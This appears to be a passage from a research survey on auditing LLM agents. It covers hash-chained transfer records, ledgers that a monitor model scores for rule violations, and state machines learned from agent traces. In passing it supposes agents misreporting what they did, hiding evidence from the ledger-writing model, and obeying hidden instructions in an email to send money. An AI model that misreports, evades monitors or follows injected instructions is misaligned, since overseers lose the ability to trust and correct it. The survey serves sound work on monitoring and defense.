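*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) argues that many failures are interface errors, which happen when the harness moves information, for example from a web page into the model's context, from the context into long-term memory, or from one agent to another. Information can get lost on the way. In one test the paper cites, software that condenses long histories kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. Information can also persist when it should have been deleted. In another study, when an agent abandoned an attempt and returned to an earlier point, the server kept data it had computed from the deleted text, which changed a decision in 25 of 63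 cases. A list of tool calls would not reveal either problem.

Shah and Kathrotia's harness writes a record at every such transfer. The record includes:

- the time and the component that acted
- any approval it relied on, and how often the system had already used that approval
- identifiers for what went in and what came out
- any checks performed, and any user constraints that were lost

The harness writes these records itself, because a model may misreport what it read or did. Each record also contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous one, so if someone later changes a record, its hash will no longer match the one stored in the next record.

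Researchers tested whether records reveal which step failed by inserting a fault into half of 240 runs. Software that traced back through records with identifiers linking inputs to outputs found the exact step at fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% using a log of tool calls and 10.8% using a standard type of trace. Removing the identifiers lowered accuracy to 48.3%.

The 98.3% isn't comparable with the 33% on TraceElephant because Shah and Kathrotia inserted six kinds of fault that their records were designed to expose. They have not yet tested the system on live workloads. If the retriever had received the correct request and misread a date, every transfer would have looked normal. Better records should therefore help most with interface errors and less with bad judgement inside a single model call, though even then they can help rule out the other components.

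### Short records for checking rules

Fuller records take longer to read, and an organisation may want to check thousands of stored runs each time it adopts a new rule. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested a method that avoids rereading the runs for each rule, using 900 runs from three benchmarks. One model reads each run once and writes a ledger, a short factual account of what the agent did, without being told which rules will be checked. Later, another model checks each rule against the ledger alone and gives the run a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

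They measure accuracy by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen rule-breaking run scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant run, with ties counting half. Suppose two rule-breaking runs score 8 and 4, and three compliant runs score 2, 4 and 5. The 8 is higher than all three compliant scores, while the 4 is higher than one and ties with another. That makes 4.5 out of 6 pairs, an AUC of 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

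The most striking result concerns four rules that require combining several facts. A model with 12 billion parameters that read ledgers did better on average than a model with 31 billion that read the full runs:

| Rule | 12B model with ledger | 31B model with full run |
|---|---|---|
| No email to an outside address the user didn't mention | 0.668 | 0.588 |
| No email to any recipient the user didn't mention | 0.840 | 0.630 |
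| No address in a spreadsheet that the user didn't mention | 0.637 | 0.649 |
| No more than $100 in total payments | 0.965 | 0.986 |
| Average | 0.777 | 0.713 |

Most of the lead comes from the second rule. Without it, the averages would be 0.757 and 0.741. The larger model also did better on two other sets of rules, including one that required adding up amounts across several orders.

The ledger probably helped because it put each action next to its recipient or amount, while in the full run these facts were scattered over tens of thousands of tokens. When the researchers gave the 12B model the full log of actions as well as the ledger, its average on the four rules fell to 0.691. Reusing a ledger to check eight rules on one run took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens, compared with 240,000 for rereading the run for each rule, although checking a single rule took slightly more tokens with a ledger.

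Ledgers worked badly when they left out details that contained the evidence. In runs where agents operated a computer, much of the evidence was in long files and command outputs, and the same 12B model scored 0.770 with ledgers and 0.896 with the full runs. It also did worse with ledgers on rules about the content of messages. In a third benchmark, ledgers often did not show whether the user or the agent had taken an action, which caused false alarms. Nagarajan and colleagues did not test agents that try to hide evidence from the model that writes the ledger.

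This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that fuller records help. A ledger can only summarise what the original record contains, so organisations should keep the full record and use ledgers for routine checks. They recommend this too, because every later check will miss any fact the ledger leaves out.

### State machines learned from past runs

Developers can also use records to build a readable model of an agent that has no explicit policy. ProbGuard, for example, counts how often an agent moves between symbolic states. In *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026), software works out the states as well.

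Researchers recorded an agent 20 times on each of 12 vulnerable computers as it tried to gain administrator rights. A language model sorted the agent's commands and the computer's replies into broad categories. An algorithm then arranged the sequences of categories in a tree and merged points after which the agent behaved in statistically similar ways, producing a state machine with a probability on each transition.

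Such a machine can reveal habits that are hard to see in a single log. On one computer, the agent found that it was allowed to run any command as administrator. In 30% of cases it used this permission at once, and in the rest it kept exploring first. The machine shows that the agent often wasted steps, but it doesn't show why.

The machines also seem to contain useful information. When software used them to suggest one step at a time to a weaker model, that model succeeded in 23 of 60 attempts on the same computers, up from 1 in 60.

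The machines need simplifying before people can easily read them. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues cut one from 57 states to 7 by keeping only the shortest paths to success. They cut another from 41 to 7 by merging groups of states, but an important step, reading a particular file, was merged into one of those groups. The researchers have not yet tested whether people understand the results or can use them to predict what the agent will do.

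A more basic limit is that the machine contains only what happened in the recorded runs. If an agent does something in one run out of a hundred, there is an 82% chance that it won't appear in 20 runs. As *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) points out, such records contain only positive examples, so a missing transition may be one the agent would never make or one that nobody has seen yet.

Developers could reduce this uncertainty by testing the agent in chosen situations, but *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) notes that this can take thousands of trials, which is impractical for an agent that works on live systems. Its method instead uses two to ten recorded runs and looks for states that every successful run passed through. With so few runs, they could all share a state that the task doesn't require.

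A learned machine can also go out of date. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, a single state machine allowed every recorded run of four different models on a customer service benchmark, which suggests that tools, tasks and prompts shape behaviour more than the model does. If so, a machine might stay accurate after a change of model but not after a new tool or a rewritten prompt. The evidence is limited, because a machine that allowed every possible run would also have allowed these.

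A machine learned from recorded runs also does not constrain the agent. If it has no path from "read an email" to "send money", the agent never sent money after reading an email in those runs, but it could still do so if an email contained hidden instructions. A monitor could raise an alarm whenever the agent takes a step that is not in the machine, but it would also raise one when the agent responds sensibly to a new situation.
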